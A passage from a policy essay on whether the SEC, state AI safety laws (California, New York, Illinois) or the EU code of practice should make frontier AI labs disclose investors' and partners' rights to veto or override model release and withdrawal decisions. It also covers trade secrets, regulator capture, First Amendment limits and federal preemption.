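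Materiality is the most serious legal problem. The SEC now says that immaterial disclosures do not serve the public interest or protect investors. But the new item would be most useful for rights that matter to safety and hardly affect the share price, such as the hypothetical loan veto that cost shareholders 0.1% of the lab's value a year. Supporters could answer that Item 404 already covers related-party deals above $120,000, a trivial sum for a company worth a trillion dollars. That supports the related-party part of the amendment better than it supports the new item.

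The SEC could not justify the item on safety grounds alone. In 1975 it concluded that it generally can't require disclosure "for the sole purpose of promoting social goals" unrelated to the securities laws. It would need to show that investors want to know who controls a lab's main product, and it could plausibly show this for the strongest rights. Courts would interpret the law themselves, so neither the broad reading of 2024 nor the narrow reading of 2026 would bind them.

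### Proposals to reduce disclosure

The current SEC is very unlikely to adopt the amendment. Its stated policy is that disclosure rules should "avoid the practical effect of dictating corporate behavior" (SEC (2026)). Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Rescind the Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) quotes Commissioner Hester Peirce supporting a "merit-neutral, materiality-centric disclosure framework". The agency has proposed several other changes that would reduce or revise what companies publish, and none appears to have become final by early December 2026.

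| Proposal | Main change | Possible effect on control rights |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-annual reporting (by May 2026) | Companies could report twice a year instead of quarterly | A veto that became material after signing could stay private for up to six months |
| Filer status (May 19) | Newly listed companies would get at least five years of lighter reporting | Annual reports could omit risk factors and the process for approving related-party deals |
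| Shareholder proposals (September 16) | The SEC would drop its rule making companies publish them | Shareholders could lose a way to request a vote on disclosing a partner's rights |
| Executive pay (November 13) | Companies would publish less about executives' pay | Would also amend Items 403, 404 and 601 |

Securities Law Blog's *SEC Proposes Simplification Of Filer Status Categories* (2026) describes the plan for semi-annual reports. The Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency* reports that the SEC would leave the publication of shareholder proposals to state law, and that no state currently requires it.

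The filer-status proposal would affect Anthropic most. Under current rules, young companies get lighter requirements for up to five years only if they stay below limits on size and revenue, and Anthropic is far too large to qualify. A company now becomes a "large accelerated filer", which faces the fullest requirements, once outside investors hold $700 million of its shares and it has filed reports with the SEC for 12 months. The proposal would raise these thresholds to $2 billion and 60 months, as Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations* explains.

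Because the 60 months would apply to companies of any size, Anthropic could report as a smaller company until its annual report for 2031. Until then, its annual and quarterly reports could omit risk factors, including its warning that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also its competitors. Anthropic would still have to publish audited accounts and discuss its finances, and it could include the risk factors voluntarily.

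The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) asks whether the very largest new companies need five years of lighter duties, so the final rule may treat them differently. The SEC argues that lighter duties would persuade more companies to list, and listed companies publish more than private ones. But reporting costs matter little to a company the size of OpenAI.

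The same proposal would delete a rule that makes small companies name each parent company and the basis of its control, whether votes or something else. Few other existing rules cover control that doesn't come from votes.

The executive pay proposal offers a small chance to pursue the amendment, because it already covers the items on large holders, related-party deals and exhibits. The public can comment for 60 days after official publication, according to Morrison Foerster. Safety researchers could use that period to suggest adding large nonvoting suppliers, though that change is different enough that the SEC would probably have to propose it separately.

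### Objections to the new item

Critics could say that existing rules already require companies to disclose anything material. The SEC makes this argument about climate risk, citing its rules on risk factors, its requirement that managers discuss known trends, and its power to punish fraud. The critics are probably right about the most powerful rights. A lab that let a partner veto the withdrawal of its main model would have trouble justifying leaving that out of a registration statement.

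But a lab can satisfy the existing rules with a general warning that leaves out who holds a right and what triggers it. The argument would also weaken if newly listed companies could drop risk factors from their annual reports, since the SEC relies on those risk factors to reveal unusual dangers.

The SEC's objection to single-topic rules is harder to answer. If AI models get their own item, other groups will ask for items on water use, animal testing or political donations, and filings will grow longer. The SEC has made rules for particular industries before, such as the one on real estate companies' mortgage loans. It could also avoid the problem by asking every listed company whether an outsider can block the withdrawal of its main product. That would cover a drugmaker whose distributor has the right to keep selling a recalled medicine. But getting answers from a few labs this way would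 require nearly 6,000 companies to check their contracts, and most would have nothing to report.

A lab might also try to avoid the disclosure item by keeping its safety process vague. If no document defines a safety decision, its lawyers could argue that no partner has a right over one. The model text prevents this by covering any decision to release or withdraw a model, whatever the reason, so the duty to disclose depends on the partner's contract, not the lab's safety policy. The item would also reduce the legal advantage labs now gain from saying little about their safety process.

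Vague contracts are a bigger problem. A lab and its partner could replace a veto with a promise to "cooperate in good faith on release timing". The lab might decide that this promise gives the partner no right to delay a release, and a court might later disagree. The item also omits a partner's right to early notice of a safety delay, unless giving notice holds up the decision. Requiring labs to disclose every consultation right would fill the disclosure with details about marketing meetings.

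### What the SEC could and could not achieve

In December 2026 the amendment would mainly affect Anthropic, because outside partners probably have few rights over models built by labs inside larger companies. It would matter more if OpenAI went public in 2027, because OpenAI would have to explain in its registration statement whether Microsoft may keep running a model that OpenAI has halted.

The SEC is well suited to collecting this information because it already has a public database, staff who review filings, and rules that make a company liable for leaving out required facts. But its staff are not experts in AI safety and could not forbid an investor's veto, so the agency is less suited to using the information.

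The SEC could achieve some of the benefit without a new rule. In 2010 it issued guidance on how its existing rules applied to climate change, and it could do the same for control rights. It could specify whether a lab must file its contracts with investors named in its registration statement, such as Amazon and Google. SEC staff reviewing a filing can also challenge a redaction that hides what triggers an investor's right over a model. Guidance would be quicker to issue than the full amendment and easier to defend in court, but a later SEC could withdraw it just as quickly.

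Most of the amendment would not apply to private labs. The limit on redactions would apply to their contracts only when a listed partner files them. The SEC could ask about control rights on Form D, but a lab could avoid the question by selling shares under another exemption. OpenAI could keep Microsoft's rights secret as long as private investors were willing to fund it.

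## A disclosure duty in AI safety law

OpenAI can avoid most securities rules by staying private, but AI safety law still applies to it as a developer of frontier models. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union regulate these developers whether or not their shares trade on an exchange. Any of these jurisdictions could add a duty to disclose investors' rights.

### What the state laws ask about investors

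The three state laws share most of their definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained or started training a frontier model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The laws require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. They also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

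California's law took effect in January 2026 and doesn't require a lab to disclose who owns it. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists ten topics that a safety framework must cover. The topic closest to investors' rights is "internal governance practices" for putting the framework into effect. A lab could cover that topic by describing its safety committee, without mentioning that a cloud partner may keep selling a model the committee has halted.

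The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with a new state office. In it, a private lab must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded lab has to name only owners of 50% or more.

Anthropic can leave Amazon and Google out of its disclosure because it went public six weeks before the law takes effect. It would have had to name both if it had stayed private. Anthropic might still have to name the founders' company, if New York treats 50.1% of the general vote as an "interest" in the lab. OpenAI must name its Foundation and Microsoft as long as each owns at least 5%. Neither lab has to describe a veto, a licence or a funding condition.

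A large developer may not operate in New York without a current ownership statement, but the fine for not filing one is $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. Anthropic earned that much about every half second in the third quarter of 2026. The state will publish the names of the labs that file, but the section does not specify whether it will publish their owners' names. The Act exempts incident reports from public-records requests but not ownership statements, so a journalist could at least request them.

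Illinois signed its law in July 2026. Thompson Coburn's *Illinois's New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* confirms that the state requires ownership details from January 2027. An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses New York's 5% and 50% thresholds. Unlike the other two states, Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit from 2028, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

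An Illinois auditor might need to read a lab's contracts with its investors. The bill entitles auditors to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, which includes assessing whether the lab has given its senior safety staff enough power. If a lab's framework lets its safety chief halt any model, an auditor can't confirm that power without knowing whether a partner could ignore the halt. But the bill doesn't specifically require auditors to read these contracts, and a lab might argue that its supply contracts are irrelevant.

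The state laws make it riskier to misdescribe a partner's power. If a private lab falsely claims that its board alone decides on releases, a state attorney general only has to show that the claim is materially misleading about how the lab manages catastrophic risk. The SEC or the FTC would have to find deceived investors or affected customers. In New York and Illinois, the penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A lab has a defense if it acted reasonably and in good faith. A lab that publishes nothing about who decides probably isn't liable for a misleading statement on that point.

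### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act regulates providers of general-purpose models and adds duties for models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act doesn't require these providers to file their investors' agreements, but the code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 comes closer to such a requirement than any of the state laws. A company that signs the code's safety chapter must describe in its safety framework whether input from outside actors influences its decisions to develop, sell or use a model, and by what process.

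An investor that a lab must consult before a release is an outside actor, so the lab should arguably describe the consultation. But the code gives governments as an example and doesn't mention investors, and a lab could read "input" as covering advice but not a contractual right to keep selling a model. The lab sends the framework to the EU's AI Office and publishes a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

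Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act.

| Law | Who owns the lab | What rights investors hold |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Not required | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act | 5% owners of private labs, 50% owners of listed ones | Not required, though the state office may consider new reporting duties |
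| Illinois SB 315 | Ownership details | Not required, though auditors might ask from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and code | Not required | Signatories describe how outsiders' input affects decisions |

No known bill or published proposal would require labs to disclose their agreements with investors. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the think tank CSIS, identifies four common elements: safety frameworks, transparency about them, risk assessment and risk mitigation. Ownership is not among them. In Congress, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would have the FTC write rules on what companies must publish about their models, including their training data, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. A transparency proposal from Anthropic would have each lab name a corporate officer responsible for its safety framework, but would not require the lab to disclose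 whether an investor could overrule that officer.

New York might be able to act without a new statute. The RAISE Act requires disclosure statements to contain "all the information required by the office", and lets the office consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. Amending the Act would be safer, because a lab would probably object that the Act's examples concern incidents and safety frameworks, not commercial contracts, and that the power to "consider" a requirement doesn't include the power to impose one.

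### A duty with two levels

At the first level, every large frontier developer would give a regulator the full text of each agreement that contains a control right, including side letters. At the second, the developer would publish a short statement that names each holder and describes the right, what triggers it and whether anyone has used it. The developer would apply the public-safety test to decide which rights to include. The regulator could check that decision against the contracts, which nobody outside the developer can do now.

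Outsiders could already write part of OpenAI's entry for Microsoft. They could list the licence as the right and the GPT-4 test in India as a possible past use of it. They couldn't complete the entry without knowing whether a halt at OpenAI binds Microsoft.

The duty would need deadlines, since labs renegotiate often. The 72-hour limit below matches the New York and Illinois deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

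| Event | Report to the regulator | Report to the public |
|---|---|---|
| The lab signs or amends an agreement with a control right | Full text within 5 business days | New statement within 10 business days |
| A holder uses a right over a safety decision | Within 72 hours | Within 30 days, or 72 hours if a halted model is still on sale |
| A holder threatens in writing to use one | Within 72 hours | Yearly total |
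| No use or threat in a quarter | Signed confirmation | None |

The shorter public deadline matters for contracts like the one with Tarn Cloud, the invented partner that may sell a model for 120 days after the lab withdraws it. Tarn's customers need to know within days when it uses that right. If the lab withdraws a model on June 1 and Tarn invokes its right the next day, then with a 30-day deadline the public could wait until July 2 to learn that a model the lab considers dangerous is still on sale.

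Labs should report lenders' threats to the regulator confidentially, because a lender whose threat succeeds never has to use its veto. Publishing each threat would be unfair to the lender, since one angry email may not reflect its considered position. Lenders would learn to make threats by phone to avoid leaving a written record, so the regulator should be able to question executives under oath.

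The duty should also give the holder a reason to get the contract filed. Under British company law, if a company borrows against its assets and nobody registers the lender's security within 21 days, the lender generally can't enforce it against the company's other creditors. Similarly, a state could refuse to let its courts enforce an unfiled right over a safety decision. Google or Microsoft would then check the filing themselves. This would work less well for contracts under another state's law, and for a partner that already has the weights and doesn't need a court's help.

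### What older disclosure systems teach

American bank regulators look at an investor's whole relationship with a bank. Under the Federal Reserve's 2020 rule, an investor with 5% of a bank's votes presumptively controls it if business between the two makes up at least 10% of the bank's revenue or expenses. At 15% of the votes, 2% of revenue or expenses is enough. Contract terms that restrict the bank's major decisions count too. A regulator of AI labs should combine ties in the same way, but also count nonvoting stock. Otherwise it would miss Amazon's ties to Anthropic, which the SEC's related-party rule also misses.

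Investors can sometimes satisfy bank regulators by promising to stay passive. Vanguard and BlackRock, which manage index funds with large bank holdings, have signed agreements with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation not to seek influence over certain banks. A cloud company could file a similar promise not to use its rights during a safety delay, and the lab could then describe those rights in a single line.

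Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the FTC and the Justice Department and usually wait 30 days before completing it. This lets officials review the contract while they can still challenge the merger. A full waiting period could endanger a lab that urgently needs cash, but the regulator could let the lab receive the money first and require it to file before any new control right takes effect. A disclosure law should not copy the merger rules' general exemption for purchases of nonvoting stock.

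Reviews of foreign ownership are useful mainly because officials can act on what companies report. An American company that wants to do classified defense work must report its foreign owners, debts, contracts and sources of revenue. If a foreign investor has too much influence, officials can approve the company on condition that American citizens with security clearances vote the investor's shares. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also accepts plans that neutralize foreign control of a reactor's owner. A lab regulator with similar powers could tell a lab to add a safety exception to a licence instead of only publishing that the licence lacks one. These powers go beyond disclosure, and the legislature would have to grant them separately.

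Since 2016, British companies have had to name the people with significant control over them in a public register. The main threshold is more than 25% of the shares or votes, but someone with less can qualify through significant influence. The government's guidance treats an absolute veto over the business plan or the chief executive's appointment as a sign of such influence, though it generally excludes ordinary lenders and suppliers. Campaigners found thousands of implausible entries in the register, including owners who were infants, but the registrar had little power to check filings until Parliament gave it the power to question them in 2023. A lab's public statement would have the same weakness if no regulator could compare it with the contracts.

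### Secrets and bargaining power

Labs would first object that their contracts contain trade secrets. But under the proposed duty, prices and technical details would go only to the regulator, and a partner's power to veto a withdrawal is hard to call a trade secret. The state laws already let labs redact trade secrets from published safety documents if they describe the kind of information they removed and why. The public statement should follow the same rule. This is stricter than the SEC's rule, which doesn't make companies publish their reasons for redacting an exhibit. A state that published real trade secrets might have to compensate the labs, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution.

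Rivals could learn from one another's terms even if prices stayed secret. In 1993, Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that ready-mixed concrete makers charged individual customers, hoping to encourage competition. The economists Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard found that prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year, probably because the makers could see when a competitor gave a discount. If Google read that Amazon could sell withdrawn Claude models for 120 days, it might demand the same. Labs could also use the statements to ask for a safety exception that a rival had obtained. Nobody knows which effect would be larger, which is a good reason to leave prices and quantities out of the public statement.

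A lab short of cash could also lose bargaining power. If the statement reveals that the lab will lose a $6 billion loan unless it releases a model by December, another lender can charge more to replace the money. But potential lenders usually see a lab's main contracts before they lend, so the statement would mostly inform people who are not involved in the negotiations. A lab might even gain from the duty, because it could tell an investor who wants a veto over withdrawals that it would have to publish the veto and that its researchers would object.

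Security is the best reason for secrecy. A full set of contracts could show where a lab's computers are, how much power they use and who holds copies of the weights. A state office that stored these contracts for every lab would be an obvious target for spies. To reduce this risk, the regulator could hold the clauses on control rights and inspect the site schedules at the lab. The Illinois bill already lets labs restrict copying of sensitive papers and require auditors to read them on the lab's premises. If several states needed the papers, they could share them through a platform that financial regulators already use. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using that platform to send confidential safety reports between states.

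### A regulator that works in secret

A regulator that works confidentially can become too close to the few companies it supervises. As of September 2026, New York's office had only just made its first full-time hire (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). It will have to deal with companies that have much larger legal teams, and its staff may hope to work for one of those companies later. The labs also pay its running costs. These payments are mandatory, so they are less worrying than voluntary contributions, but a handful of companies that provide the whole budget will expect the office to listen to them.

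The state has since added some capacity. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement team on November 17. The team is separate from the office that handles registration, so either could notice if the other was too lenient with a lab.

The public statement would be another check, since a former employee or a partner's lawyer who knew the contract could spot an omission. The regulator should also report each year how many agreements it read, how many public statements it made labs correct and how many uses of control rights it learned of. Illinois bars auditors and labs from having a financial interest in each other. The regulator's staff should face the same rule and have to wait before joining a lab. These measures would reduce the risk of capture but not remove it. Even a weak regulator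 that had the contracts would be an improvement, because FTC staff have read some of these agreements, but only once, for a study that did not reveal who held which right.

### Would the duty survive a free-speech challenge?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak, so a lab could challenge a disclosure duty in court. The result would depend largely on which test the court used.

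The test most favorable to the state comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisement that failed to say losing clients might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. Several appeals courts have since accepted purposes other than preventing deception. One of them, the Second Circuit, which covers New York, applied the test in 2009 to calorie counts on restaurant menus.

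In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to apply *Zauderer* to the conflict-minerals rule, which required companies to state in their reports and on their websites that certain products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The court held in 2015 that *Zauderer* covers advertising and labels at the point of sale, not reports to investors. It also regarded the phrase as a moral judgment that made companies confess to having blood on their hands. Under this ruling, a state that required a lab to make a public statement would have to prove that the requirement directly serves an important interest. That would be hard, because the evidence that disclosure changes companies' behavior comes mainly from mines and smelters.

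*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories of content such as hate speech and disinformation. The federal appeals court for the western states held that X would probably win its challenge, because the law made companies give opinions on contested political subjects. California later agreed not to enforce those reporting requirements.

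Courts have recently been more willing to allow laws that require factual reporting. In August 2025 the same appeals court upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies report the reasons for large price increases, in a case brought by the industry's trade association. xAI sued California over a separate law that requires AI companies to publish summaries of their training data, and in March 2026 a federal judge refused to block that law while the case continued.

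A list of contract terms resembles the Oregon reports more than the reports in *X Corp.* "Tarn may sell a model for 120 days after we withdraw it" is a factual statement, and people with opposite views on AI can agree that it is true. But the lab would have to give an opinion if the form were headed "Threats to safe AI" or required the lab to explain why a right was hazardous. Even the public-safety test creates some risk of this, because the lab would have to judge what might change an outsider's mind. The statute should therefore list the covered clauses in neutral terms, and the regulator should decide doubtful cases.

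The confidential filing helps the state's defense by showing that the state tried to keep publication to a minimum. But a lab could also use it to argue that a regulator who already has every contract does not need to make the lab publish anything. In the conflict-minerals litigation, the court thought that the government could have compiled its own list of affected products from companies' filings. Likewise, if a court struck down the requirement that the lab publish a statement, the regulator could write and publish the summary itself. The state would then be speaking in its own words, and the remaining dispute would be over trade secrets.

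### Federal attempts to override state law

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told officials to identify state laws whose disclosure duties might violate the First Amendment. An executive order alone can't cancel a state law. Illinois passed its Act despite the administration's strong opposition, as Levi and colleagues note.

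Congress has since considered narrower plans. A bipartisan House draft, the Great American AI Act, would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). It would replace them with federal duties covering disclosure, audits and whistleblowers (DLA Piper, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*). ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* says that the override focuses on the development of frontier models, and that the federal disclosure and audit duties would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

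Such an override would probably block a duty to disclose investors' rights if that duty were part of the RAISE Act, because the duty would apply only to frontier developers. It might also block New York's ownership list. For three years, labs would then have to publish only what Congress required, and published summaries of the draft don't mention investors.

In July, some of the draft's supporters introduced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill would set uniform national standards for transparency, independent audits and incident reports. If it moves forward, it would be the natural place for the two-level duty, because a single federal regulator could read each contract once and labs would not have to send copies to several states.

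Neither bill looks close to becoming law. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that Congress had no consensus in September and that Trump still opposed regulation. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, notes that many members elected to Congress in November want stricter rules, but that any bill must survive a presidential veto. Londono hopes this will produce light regulation. A duty to disclose contract terms is among the lighter options, because it doesn't restrict what a lab may build or sell.

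States could also put the duty in general company law rather than AI law. Delaware, where many labs are incorporated, could require every large company to list outsiders' vetoes over its main products in its annual report to the state. Such a rule would be harder to override with a statute about AI development. But it would burden thousands of companies that have nothing to do with AI, and Delaware earns much of its revenue from companies that can incorporate elsewhere.

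### Publishing without a law

A lab could publish the same statement now, at almost no cost and without a regulator. Neither a free-speech challenge nor a federal override could stop it from doing so. Labs have already published some terms that no rule clearly required, such as Anthropic's trust agreement and the October 2025 summary of Microsoft's rights over OpenAI's models.

Economists' theory of how voluntary disclosure might spread works only if outsiders know that labs have something to disclose. If customers and researchers then assumed the worst about any lab that stayed silent, the lab with the best contracts would publish first, then the second best, until only the lab with the worst contracts had a reason to stay silent. But when labs publish nothing, outsiders can't tell a lab with no investor vetoes from one with a secret veto.

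A more practical obstacle is that commercial contracts usually contain confidentiality clauses, so a lab may need Microsoft's permission to describe Microsoft's rights. A partner has good reason to refuse if its rights are embarrassing. These clauses normally make an exception for disclosures that the law requires, so a statute could let a lab disclose rights that it couldn't disclose voluntarily.

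A voluntary statement can also go out of date just when it matters. A lab that describes its investors' rights in a good year might accept a loan on harsh terms during a cash shortage and quietly stop updating the page. Leaving the old statement online could be misleading under state law, but taking it down would probably be legal. A lab could make a promise to disclose these rights harder to abandon by writing it into its safety framework, because New York and Illinois can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework. The lab could still amend the framework, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.
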